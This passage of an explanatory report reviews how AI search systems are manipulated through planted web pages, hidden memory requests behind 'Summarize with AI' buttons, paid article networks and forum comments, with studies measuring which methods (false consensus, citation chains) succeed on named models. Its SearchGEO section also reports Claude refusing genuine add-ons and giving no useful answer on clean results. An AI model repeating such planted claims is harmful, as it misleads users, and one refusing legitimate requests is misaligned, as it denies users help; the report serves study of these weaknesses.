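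### A made-up concept and two less successful topics

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) come closer to that comparison in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They tested ten AI search systems, four from American companies and six from Chinese ones. They first recorded which websites each system cited in answers to 120 questions. Ordinary users could publish on six to ten of each system's ten most-cited sites.

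In April 2026, the researchers posted articles on nine such sites about three subjects: an invented technical concept, an invented product and an opinion on a real technology debate. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures, called markers, that would reveal its influence on an answer. The researchers then questioned all ten systems daily for a week.

| Subject | Systems that cited an article within seven days | Answers citing an article, after the first citation | Answers containing a marker, after the first citation |
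|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a real debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The last two columns include only systems that cited the articles at least once, starting from the day of each system's first citation. Over the whole week and all three subjects, systems cited the articles in 17.5% of answers and repeated a marker in 7.5%. Even for the made-up concept, a citation often had no visible effect on the answer's text. Perplexity cited an article in 37% of its answers after the first citation but never repeated a marker, while the Chinese assistant Doubao repeated one in 66%.

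Southern (2026) writes in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, a summary of the study, that the other topics "mostly didn't land". Liu and colleagues' explanation for the opinion is that people had already written a great deal about the debate, so the new articles were a small part of what the systems could find.

The result for the product is harder to explain, because nobody had written about the product before either. The type of question may be the reason. For the concept, the researchers asked for a definition, its uses and a comparison, and only their own articles could supply the definition. For the product, they asked what would suit a certain situation, how options compared and what to buy, and a system could answer much of that from pages about real products. Liu and colleagues warn that novelty, competition and type of question all changed together,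 so their results can't isolate one cause.

Their follow-up test suggests that made-up products do not always fail. They invented ten more topics, including products, places, food and entertainment, and published three posts about each. Nine of the ten topics left a trace in at least one system, and a typical topic reached about five systems. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. *GEOHunter* (2026) reports that a national consumer-rights broadcast in China in March 2026 showed assistants recommending a fictitious product as the best in its category. A lack of earlier sources clearly helps but does not guarantee success. One of the ten new topics left no trace, and the Chinese assistant Qwen never cited the made-up concept, although it cited articles on both other subjects on the first day.

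As in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, the choice of site had a large effect. Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of matching articles about little-known places. They published one of each pair on a site that AI systems often cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the often-cited site produced a visible effect first. The best result for a rarely cited site was an effect after 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week. Germain's personal website did much better, perhaps because his page's title closely matched his question. The topics Liu and colleagues chose had little competition, but they were real places that other people had written about.

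AI search tools can also keep citing false content after its source is deleted. Doubao cited the made-up concept on the first day, while ChatGPT took several days. On the eleventh day, the researchers deleted all their articles and kept asking questions. Citations became less frequent, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the made-up concept four days later, when the test ended. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because of stored copies or slow updates to search indexes. A user who followed one of those links to check the answer would not have found the page.

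## The trade in articles written for AI assistants

Researchers and journalists planted false pages to learn what AI search systems would repeat. By 2026, businesses could pay for a service that influenced AI answers through web content, or do so through their own websites.

### Buttons with a hidden request

Some websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own AI assistant and asks it to summarize the page. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that some companies had hidden a second request behind the button, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, and they came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. One sold security products.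 Free software made such buttons easy to add.

Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning". It targets the assistant's memory, the notes that some assistants keep about a user between conversations. A planted memory affects only the person who clicked, whereas a planted web page can influence anyone whose question leads the system to it. But the memory can slant that person's later conversations even when the assistant runs no search, and it remains after the company deletes the page, until the user finds and removes it.

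The 50 requests were attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or how often an assistant followed the request. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported. The count probably misses many buttons because it includes only links sent by email.

### A wristband that did not exist

On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV used its annual consumer-rights show to expose businesses that sell GEO. According to CCTV's account, republished in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI"投毒",你搜索的答案可能是广告*, an industry insider bought a GEO program on a shopping site and tested it with an invented wristband called Apollo-9, which had absurd features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". The program wrote more than ten articles about the wristband, with invented user feedback and a rating that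 put it first in its industry, and posted two of them. Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9 by name. The model's answer repeated the invented features and described the wristband as suitable for middle-aged and older people.

Nobody else had written about the Apollo-9, so this result resembles the BBC's hot dog test. Over the next three days, the program posted 11 more articles: eight supposed expert reviews, two rankings and one user review. The insider then ran a harder test by asking for a good health wristband without naming one, so the Apollo-9 had to compete with real products. Two AI models listed it near the top of their recommendations.

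CCTV did not name the models or report how many others the insider tried or how often he repeated the question. Some retellings make the result look stronger. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) follows CCTV's sequence, but Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, writes that two models began recommending the wristband within hours. CCTV reported results that fast only for the question that named the wristband. China Media Project (2026) links the Chinese trade to the practice that Microsoft found and describes it as embedding hidden instructions. But the Apollo-9 articles, as CCTV describes them, contained visible false reviews and rankings, which is evidence manipulation rather than prompt injection.

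ByteDance said that such systems had not affected its assistant Doubao, according to Cheng, and Alibaba said that the core reasoning ability of its model Qwen was unaffected. Qwen could still have recommended the wristband, because a model can reason well from false search results. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that some users were still getting recommendations for the Apollo-9 a day after the show, though most chatbots soon described it as fictitious. By then, the chatbots could draw on news reports about the fake.

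Before the broadcast, a Chinese reporter ran a similar test with an invented smart cup whose name sounds like "all fake". Several leading AI products recommended it within hours and added a false reference price, according to the legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026). In the United States, a researcher got ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant brand over real products, according to Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026). People have little reason to publicize failed tests, so these reports don't show how often the method fails.

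### Promises and prices

One Chinese vendor told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any AI platform. It also said that it had to keep publishing because frequent model updates changed which articles the models picked up. The operator of the program used in the Apollo-9 test described a supporting business in which websites charge a few tens of yuan to publish an article, and some publish hundreds a day. He conceded that the practice was improper, but said that many merchants wanted to "poison" the answers themselves while everyone else refrained, which is the prisoner's dilemma in Hu's model.

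Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that a vendor quoted 3,600 yuan ($522) per quarter for a single keyword and promised results within seven working days. Caixin Global (2026) reports that some publicly listed companies meet GEO vendors before publishing their earnings, to shape what investors will read when they ask an AI about the results. This costs about 50,000 yuan per quarter. Clients use such services to push down bad news about themselves and to plant damaging information about competitors.

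The vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI assistant will see the tailored version. That would be far above the 31% that Guerra and colleagues achieved on topics with almost no other sources. What a vendor writes about a company's earnings also has to compete with regulatory filings and news reports.

Estimates of the market's size are hard to reconcile. The Chinese research firm iiMedia puts China's GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025, up 67% in a year, and expects the world market to grow from $11.3 billion in 2025 to $266.3 billion in 2030. Caixin Global cites another firm's forecast of $7.3 billion for 2031, which is less than iiMedia's world figure for 2025, so the two firms must be counting different things. Shares of some leading Chinese companies associated with GEO nearly doubled within a month in early 2026, according to Zhejiang Fazhi Bao.

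### Mapping a network from two purchased articles

In *GEOHunter*, published in November 2026, Sean Tang and colleagues set out to measure how much of this content exists and how much reaches AI answers. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. One account was on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and the other was on 360kuai, which belongs to the search company Qihoo 360.

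A promotional article has to name its client. The researchers therefore looked up what else the two accounts had promoted, and searched for other accounts that wrote about the same little-known brands. They accepted an account into the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signs of coordination:

- It promoted several clients.
- It used the same or nearly the same title as another account for the same client.
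- It wrote about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

The researchers found more client names to search for in the accepted accounts. They also used names from Bilibili to start a search on Baijiahao, Baidu's self-publishing platform.

They accepted 3,755 accounts, collected articles from 2,016 of them, and then excluded 31 genuine news outlets. The remaining 1,985 accounts had published 466,357 promotional articles, or "placements".

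Only the two purchased articles are certain to be paid promotion. For the rest, the researchers relied on names and wording in the titles, a text classifier and each account's history. An annotator who checked 153 articles on Bilibili agreed with 89% of the labels. In a sample of 72 accounts, the rule for identifying network accounts accepted 60 of the 65 that an annotator assigned to the network. It also accepted five of the seven that the annotator considered ordinary, so the totals may include some innocent accounts. But the researchers estimate that they found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts that their method could reach, so the network could easily be larger than they measured.

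About 96% of the network's articles for little-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services. Consumer goods made up 36%, health products 17%, financial services 14%, and beauty and education 13% each. GEO vendors also used the network to advertise themselves. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam, by contrast, found mostly gambling, pornography and other illicit trade.

The articles changed as Chinese assistants began to search the web. On the main Bilibili accounts, excluding those that mostly publish car makers' press releases, ranked product lists grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The client normally came first in its own list. Established accounts changed little, and most of the growth came from new accounts, where ranked lists made up 79% of placements.

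Few people follow these accounts on Bilibili, where the median network account had nine followers, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets the researchers found there. One account with a news-style name had published 915 articles for 44 clients and had three followers. Such an account would normally be useless to an advertiser, but an AI search system can find and cite an article that no person has read. On Baijiahao, however, the median network account had thousands of followers.

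The accounts also tended to post about the same client in the same weeks. For a typical little-known client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when one account posted about the client, another did too. To see how often this would happen by chance, the researchers shifted each account's calendar by a random number of weeks, which kept its posting rhythm but removed any coordination with the others. The overlap fell to 29.4%.

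The observed overlap was greater than chance would plausibly explain for 98 of 175 clients. Without coordination, a test of this kind would flag only about nine. Because same-day posting was one of the signs used to accept accounts, the selection itself could have produced this result. When the researchers left out accounts accepted only on that basis, the result held for 101 of 174 clients. The evidence was weaker on the other platforms, and on 360kuai no client passed once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

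Copying between platforms is further evidence of coordination. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five titles, and the second account in a pair typically posted a title 32 minutes after the first. This timing suggests that the paired accounts publish jointly, but it does not show who runs them or whether one company controls them all.

### Three estimates of the network's share

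In October 2026, the researchers asked nine AI search systems nine questions about product and service categories, usually three times each. The answers cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. Depending on how they counted, 4.5%, 7.2% or 20% of these pages came from the network.

The strict count includes a page only if a network account wrote it. The extended count adds pages that have the same title as a network article for the same client, or a byline that names a network account, so it includes copies on other websites. The broad count adds every page that mentions the client.

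Suppose the network promotes a certain weedkiller. An article about it by one of the network's known accounts is in all three counts. A news portal's copy of that article is only in the extended and broad counts, and an honest review in a gardening magazine is only in the broad count. The strict count is therefore too low, because it misses copies and articles by undiscovered accounts, while the broad count includes coverage that nobody paid for. Even the broad count could miss a few network pages, such as an article by an undiscovered account that promotes a different client.

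The researchers then used 14 other questions, each about a category in which one of the network's clients had run a long campaign. They compared how often the answers named the clients with how often they named the leading brands in the same categories.

| AI search system | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the category leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
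| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | too few answers | too few answers |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |
| **All** | **4.5%** | **7.2%** | **20%** | **52%** | **68%** |

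Baidu's assistant Wenxin cited the network most, largely through Baidu's own platform, Baijiahao. Most of the other systems reached the network's articles mainly through copies on other sites. The systems cited only 17 of the 453 accounts on Bilibili and Baijiahao that had written for the clients in the first nine questions.

The percentages apply only to questions the network was trying to influence, so its share of all AI answers must be far smaller. The researchers asked the questions from the United States and could not test Doubao, the most widely used Chinese assistant. They tested ChatGPT and Gemini through developer interfaces, using older models, including 2024 versions of GPT-4o, so the results may not match what users of the current apps see.

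### Whether the articles make the difference

Across the 14 categories, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the category leaders 68% of the time. The study didn't measure how often answers would have named the clients without the articles, so it can't show how much the articles helped, though 52% seems high for little-known brands. The gap between clients and leaders is also uncertain because the study covered only 14 questions. When the researchers allowed for differences between questions, the plausible range ran from clients trailing by 37 percentage points to leading by seven.

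Among the 14 clients, the number of articles placed in the previous year had no clear relation to how often answers named them, though one might expect a relation if the articles were responsible. All 14 had large campaigns, so the researchers also asked one question for each of 40 other clients with widely varying numbers of placements. The quarter with the fewest placements appeared in 11 of 30 answers, and the quarter with the most appeared in 13 of 30. It is still possible that the first few articles help and that further ones add nothing.

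The category mattered much more. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories, including exam preparation, and at most 17% of the time in four, including cat food and air conditioners. The researchers could not explain this difference.

In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited at least one page that mentioned it, and 15% of the time when they did not. This fits with the articles influencing the answers, but a brand with a good reputation would also appear on many pages and in many answers, and some of the clients have genuine coverage. In the same set, ChatGPT cited no page in the strict or extended count, yet it named the client in 26% of its answers. Some of those mentions may come from honest sources or from the model's training, and others from network pages that the researchers did not recognize. *GEOHunter* therefore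 shows that the network's articles reach AI answers, but does not establish how much they change them.

When researchers asked AI assistants whether a stock-advice company that the network promoted was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalized it. But when they asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one vendor that advertised through the network.

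### One king and four queens

In one large campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming the client, a bicycle brand, between June 2024 and September 2026. Most were rankings, and many described a hierarchy of bicycle makers with "one king and four queens", in which the client was king.

The researchers asked the nine systems to rank brands of road bike. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy, with the client as king, in two of its three answers. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 mentioned the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Gemini also repeated the claim, citing one of the network's articles on Bilibili. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

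The phrase is distinctive enough to work almost like the markers that Liu and colleagues planted in their test articles, but they knew they had written the only source. In this case, Wenxin cited two articles that share a passage of 2,630 characters, one from the network and one on the car website PCauto. The researchers had not linked the PCauto article to the network, and they could not tell which text was the original or which one Wenxin relied on. As with a planted phone number, checking the cited pages would have revealed nothing wrong.

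### New formats after exposure

After CCTV's broadcast featured ranked lists, the network of accounts used fewer of them. Titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the broadcast.

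The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until the end of August. In the first days of September, 71 of its 80 new articles took other forms. Many of these claimed to correct misleading rankings or AI answers, then presented the client's "real" standing. The change coincided with a bulletin about GEO from China's internet regulator, but the researchers have no evidence that the bulletin caused it. Clients may have started ordering a different kind of article.

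Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (June 2026) found that the trade had continued and that the exposure had made it better known. Vendors who used to offer to influence a model's answers now advertised "source management" or a more accurate understanding of the brand. Many customers were small or new brands, often in health products, cosmetics and household appliances, that could not afford to advertise on the big platforms.

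### Western agencies and doubtful proof

American and European businesses also buy GEO. *GEO Services Cost* (Moraru, 2026) puts agency fees at $10,000 to more than $50,000 a month, and software for tracking a brand's visibility at $29 to more than $1,000. These figures come from a public relations trade site with an interest in the market, so they indicate asking prices at most. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarized by PPC Land, found that businesses pay substantial sums to shape how ChatGPT and other assistants describe them, partly by placing statements on several websites about a brand's authority. According to *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the SEO consultant Lily Ray told the BBC that AI chatbots are much easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago.

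Others in the industry doubt that GEO is a separate service. One practitioner told Digiday that 80% of success in AI search comes from good ordinary SEO, and that a vendor who does not say so is selling "snake oil". The retest by Puerto and colleagues supports this view.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the research, assigns low confidence to the claim that honest GEO produces lasting gains across several AI search systems. It also rejects the 40% gain from the 2023 tests as a general result.

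Some methods work on live pages. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and Jin (2026) published web pages for 80 fictional brands and applied five rewriting methods from earlier research. With CORE, the method of Jin and colleagues, the product on the rewritten page ranked first in 82.5% of ChatGPT's rankings. The rate was 73.8% with the web addresses in one fixed order and 93.8% with the order reversed. An agency's client would first have to get its page onto the list of pages ChatGPT ranks.

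Buyers also have trouble telling whether they got what they paid for. According to Beijing Youth Daily, vendors ask the AI about a product category before and after their work, and consider the job basically done if the client was missing before and appears after. But answers vary a great deal even without manipulation. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* describes a study by Rand Fishkin of the research company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of an AI tracking startup. In it, 600 volunteers ran the same 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times, and the chance of getting the same list of brands twice was below one in 100.

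Suppose a weedkiller already appears in 20% of answers. Even if the vendor does nothing, the chance that the weedkiller is missing from one answer and present in the next is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. If the vendor may ask up to five times after the work and report the best answer, the chance that the weedkiller appears at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that Fishkin and O'Donnell found the share of answers naming a brand to be steadier than the brand's position in the list. A client could therefore measure that share by asking the same questions many times before and after a campaign, and compare the change with that of similar products whose makers bought no articles.

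## Controlled tests of planted comments and false consensus

Buyers of GEO can rarely tell whether the articles they paid for changed an answer, and the study of the Chinese network could not establish this either. To measure cause and effect, researchers have to change what a model reads and keep everything else the same. Two studies did this in 2026 using software between the AI search system and the search engine that altered some results before they reached the model, so nobody had to publish false content. Zhang and colleagues added comments to forum pages that research agents had found on their own. Chen and colleagues gave 13 models search results that included false pages, sometimes several that seemed to agree independently.

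### Forum pages that keep coming back

Zhang and colleagues used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as canceling a Comcast or Amazon subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding a Mexican restaurant. They chose topics where people value other customers' advice and manipulation could be profitable, so the questions do not represent all searches. Many were rewordings of the same starter question. The open-source agents STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink researched each question, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports.

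Differently worded searches often led to the same pages, so someone trying to manipulate an agent may not need to predict what it will search for. User-generated content made up 16.7% to 23.4% of the pages each agent retrieved, and Reddit supplied more than half of it. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved some of these user-generated pages for two or more questions. STORM retrieved 163 such pages, including one for 16 different questions.

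Some of this recurrence comes from the study's design, since rewordings of one question should lead to similar results. Recurrence also varied by topic. In STORM's searches, questions about canceling Comcast produced 48 recurring pages, while questions about weight-loss supplements produced only one. The researchers suggest that health authorities and similar sites dominate the supplement results.

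### A comment on one page

For each agent and topic, the software altered one of the recurring pages whenever the agent's own search returned it, adding a comment that promoted an invented product or service.

| Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

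These figures fit the formula for mention. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 is about 0.307, so out of a thousand reports, about 606 would have the altered page among their search results, and about 307 of those would name the invented product.

The agents' results differed because they are built differently. STORM retrieves the most pages, so it was the most likely to find the altered one. OmniThink keeps only the passages closest in meaning to each part of its report, and this step seems to have discarded many of the comments. Co-STORM cited the altered page whenever its search returned it, but named the product in only about half of those reports. Counting citations instead of product mentions would therefore have raised the measured success rate for Co-STORM from 30.7% to 60.6%.

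When three pages in a topic carried the comment, exposure rose for all three agents and mentions of the product rose to between 32.8% and 45.8%. More exposure did not always lead to more mentions. When the comment appeared throughout a forum community, OmniThink's exposure reached 86.4%, but only 20.0% of its reports named the product, slightly fewer than with a single page.

In these tests, the software added the comment to the search snippet because Reddit blocks the agents from reading its threads directly. On the real web, the search engine selects the snippet text and might well omit a new comment in a long thread. The exposure rates therefore assume that the comment is in the snippet whenever the page appears in the search results.

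A further test avoided this assumption by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, in which the comment was a small part of the text. With three altered pages per topic, agents that retrieved one of them named the product in 52.5% of reports (Co-STORM), 40.6% (STORM) and 29.7% (OmniThink). With snippets, the rates were 61.9%, 52.4% and 41.7%. The surrounding discussion reduced the effect by about ten percentage points, but most of it remained.

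The agents were also less likely to name an invented option on some subjects. Depending on the agent, between 45% and 100% of reports with exposure named an invented alternative to the roadside-assistance company AAA, while 0% to 30% named an invented cryptocurrency investment. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more skeptical of an unknown cryptocurrency than of an unknown towing service. Each topic had only about 16 questions, so the rates for single topics are rough.

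GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports. Because the study used the same writing model to compare three ways of processing search results, it can't show how the same agents would perform with a better model. The choice of model mattered a great deal in the other study.

### A supplement that does not exist

After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a supplement forum on Reddit recognized that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through the forum and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then ran a larger test, in which Co-STORM answered 460 questions they had collected from online communities that discuss supplements and other substances, most of which US regulators have not approved. The planted text promoted a compound that does not exist.

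The altered text reached the agent for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%). The compound was named in 46 reports, or 46.5% of those exposed to the text and 10% of all reports. The researchers describe these 46 as recommendations, but they counted them by searching for the compound's name, which would also count a report that warned against it.

The overall rate of 10% is about a third of Co-STORM's rate in the main test, and nearly all of the difference arises because the text reached the agent less often. When it did, it worked almost as well as before (46.5% against 50.6%). The researchers attribute the lower rates to the greater variety of the questions, which fewer pages could cover. The 21.5% exposure rate may still be high for ordinary health questions, because these questions came from forum posts and may lead back to forums more easily.

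### Forum pages in Gemini's and OpenAI's reports

The researchers also put the 176 questions to two commercial products, Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research. They did not attack either product because they could not intercept the companies' searches and would have had to publish false content on the live web. They could only examine the pages the finished reports cited.

User-generated content accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and three of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). In every topic, Gemini cited at least one such page for several questions, and it cited one video, about canceling Comcast's Xfinity service, 19 times. Gemini therefore reads pages where a planted comment could appear, but whether it would repeat the comment is unknown.

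OpenAI's rate may be as low as 0.4% because its agent seldom retrieves forum pages, retrieves them without using them, or uses them without citing them. Only the last would leave its users exposed to planted comments, and a list of citations doesn't show which explanation is correct.

How often AI search cites forums also depends on the question, and this study used topics that people often discuss in forums. An industry analysis cited by Zhang and colleagues ranks Reddit as the most cited site across ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. But in the earlier audit of trending searches, half of them about sports, Reddit supplied less than 1% of the references in AI Overviews.

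For any of these methods to work on a real forum, a comment has to survive the moderators long enough for a search engine to pick it up. The researchers did not test how often that would happen.

### Thirteen models and five kinds of manipulation

In SearchGEO, the test by Chen and colleagues, the model under test ran its own searches and saw mostly real Google results. The 44 questions asked for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology, with 11 questions in each area. For every question, the researchers invented a product or service and tried to get the model to endorse it. They compared five kinds of manipulation:

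- Hidden text: a page contains text that software extracts but a browser does not display.
- Misleading snippet: the search snippet makes a claim that does not appear on the page.
- False authority: one page poses as the work of a research institution or an expert.
- False consensus: three pages of different types, such as a news article and a forum thread, support the product without mentioning one another.
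- Citation chain: one page poses as an authority, a review cites it, and a forum post cites both.

The hidden text was either an instruction to the model or a claim presented as fact, which made six conditions in total. The table shows how often eight of the 13 models endorsed the invented product, along with the average for all 13.

| Model | Hidden order | Hidden fact | Misleading snippet | False authority | False consensus | Citation chain | Overall |
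|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 18.2% | 2.3% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% | 7.6% |
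| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average of 13** | 0.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 13.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall rate, endorsing the invented product in 83 of 264 answers (31.4%), but its rate ranged from 2.3% to 72.7% depending on the method. Out of 44 answers per method, it endorsed the product in one with a hidden order, eight with a hidden fact, one with a misleading snippet, 12 with false authority, 32 with false consensus and 29 with a citation chain. The overall rate would have been 55% if the researchers had tested only the last three methods, and under 8% if they had tested only the first three. Overall rates are useful for comparing models under the same test, but they depend on the mix of methods, and a real manipulator would not spend half the effort on methods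 that rarely work.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed an invented product in 264 attempts. If the attempts were independent, this result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger because the attempts reused the same 44 questions.

Success rates also varied by subject. Averaged across all the models, citation chains succeeded in 65.7% of answers about consumer technology and 18.2% of those about finance. False consensus succeeded in 42.0% of legal answers and 8.4% of health answers.

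### Why false consensus works better than orders

Developers train their models to recognize and ignore instructions that arrive in search results. Chen and colleagues argue that this training does nothing against false evidence, because it contains no instructions. The results for hidden text support this, at least for Gemini 3 Flash, which accepted eight of the supposed facts but followed only one of the instructions.

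Trusting agreement is reasonable when the sources are independent. Suppose a reviewer praises a good weedkiller 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, and a reader starts with even odds that a product is good. One favorable review raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Three independent favorable reviews raise them to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), a probability of over 98%. If the same reviewer wrote all three, the second and third add nothing, so the probability stays at 80%. If the seller wrote them, they are not evidence, because the seller would have praised the product whether it was good or bad.

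The model misjudges whether sources are independent. The researchers tested this by varying the number of false pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The model endorsed the product in 39% of answers when shown one page supporting it, 55% with two different pages and 77% with three. Showing it several copies of one false authority made hardly any difference. Removing duplicate pages from search results would do little against false consensus, because the pages that changed the model's answers were not duplicates.

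This part of the study covered only the model most easily influenced by agreement, but the citation chain was more effective than false consensus in nine of the 13 models, sometimes by a wide margin, as with Kimi K2.6 (29.5% against 2.3%). The researchers infer that most models require an authority before they trust an unfamiliar name. In both conditions, every false page had the same origin.

### Answers that shift without an endorsement

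A false page can also influence an answer that does not recommend the product. In the weedkiller example, the model might leave out an established brand that the false pages criticize, or mention the new product as something people discuss.

To measure this, the researchers had a judge model score each answer from 0, in line with a correct reference answer, to 1, in line with the manipulator's aim. They then subtracted the score of the same model's answer with clean search results. They call a rise of 0.3 or more without an endorsement a "silent shift". Among answers without an endorsement, silent shifts occurred in 15.0% of those for citation chains, 9.6% for false authority, 8.8% for false consensus, and between 2.5% and 2.7% for hidden text and misleading snippets. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 had eight silent shifts in its 264 answers.

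Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, because each is measured by comparing only two answers, and a model's answers vary. Hidden text moved the failed answers slightly away from the manipulator's aim on average, yet about 2.5% of them still counted as silent shifts, which gives a rough idea of how often chance produces one. Even if chance produced shifts at a similar rate under citation chains, it would not explain most of the 15%.

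A second judge, which was not told about the manipulation, rated how credible each answer looked. Answers that endorsed the invented product averaged 0.39 out of 1, while the others averaged 0.79, so many of the manipulated answers would have looked doubtful to a careful reader. The models were worse at detecting this problem in their own answers. On consumer technology, they rated their own manipulated answers 0.61 on average, while the second judge rated the same answers 0.30.

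### Fabricated add-ons for AI assistants

A recommendation can do more damage when the user, or an agent acting for the user, installs what the model suggests. Chen and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users can extend with add-ons called skills. They wrote ten high-stakes scenarios, such as booking travel or running a payroll, and compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4-mini, the two most resistant models in the main test.

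When three false pages agreed on a fabricated add-on, GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in all ten scenarios and supplied the install command. Claude rejected it every time. But when the search results were clean, Claude didn't give a useful answer in any of the ten scenarios, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw itself or its genuine add-ons. GPT-5.4-mini gave reasonable answers in all ten.

Claude's refusals depended partly on the stakes. When the researchers changed four scenarios so that the add-on would only read information, such as flight prices, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer in three of the four. Claude did not reject another assistant, Hermes Agent, or ordinary developer tools when asked a few clean questions about them, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. GPT accepted false add-ons more broadly. In 18 scenarios across OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Anthropic's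 own skills, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 fabricated add-ons, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude accepted none.

GPT-5.4-mini resisted almost everything in the main test but almost nothing here. Even hidden text, which had never worked on it before, succeeded in all four scenarios. The model ran only 1.36 searches per question in the main test, and the researchers infer that it relied on its training data instead. That data would have covered well-known password managers and diabetes treatments, but probably very little about add-ons for recent software.

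Claude resisted differently, often pointing out that some results looked coordinated and answering from the others. The add-on test shows how such suspicion can harm a genuine product that is new to the model. The main test did not measure how often models rejected genuine new products, so Claude's 0% may look less impressive to a small company with a real product.

### Placement and the judge

Chen and colleagues placed the false pages in the search results themselves. In ordinary use, false consensus would require three pages to get there at once. Suppose each page had an independent one-in-ten chance of appearing. The chance of all three would be one in a thousand. One page alone would appear in 24.3% of searches and exactly two in 2.7%. With the rates measured for one, two and three pages, Gemini 3 Flash would endorse the product in

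0.243 × 0.39 + 0.027 × 0.55 + 0.001 × 0.77 ≈ 0.11,

or 11% of answers instead of 77%. Pages on one subject tend to appear together, so the true figure could be higher, and a subject with few other sources would raise it further.

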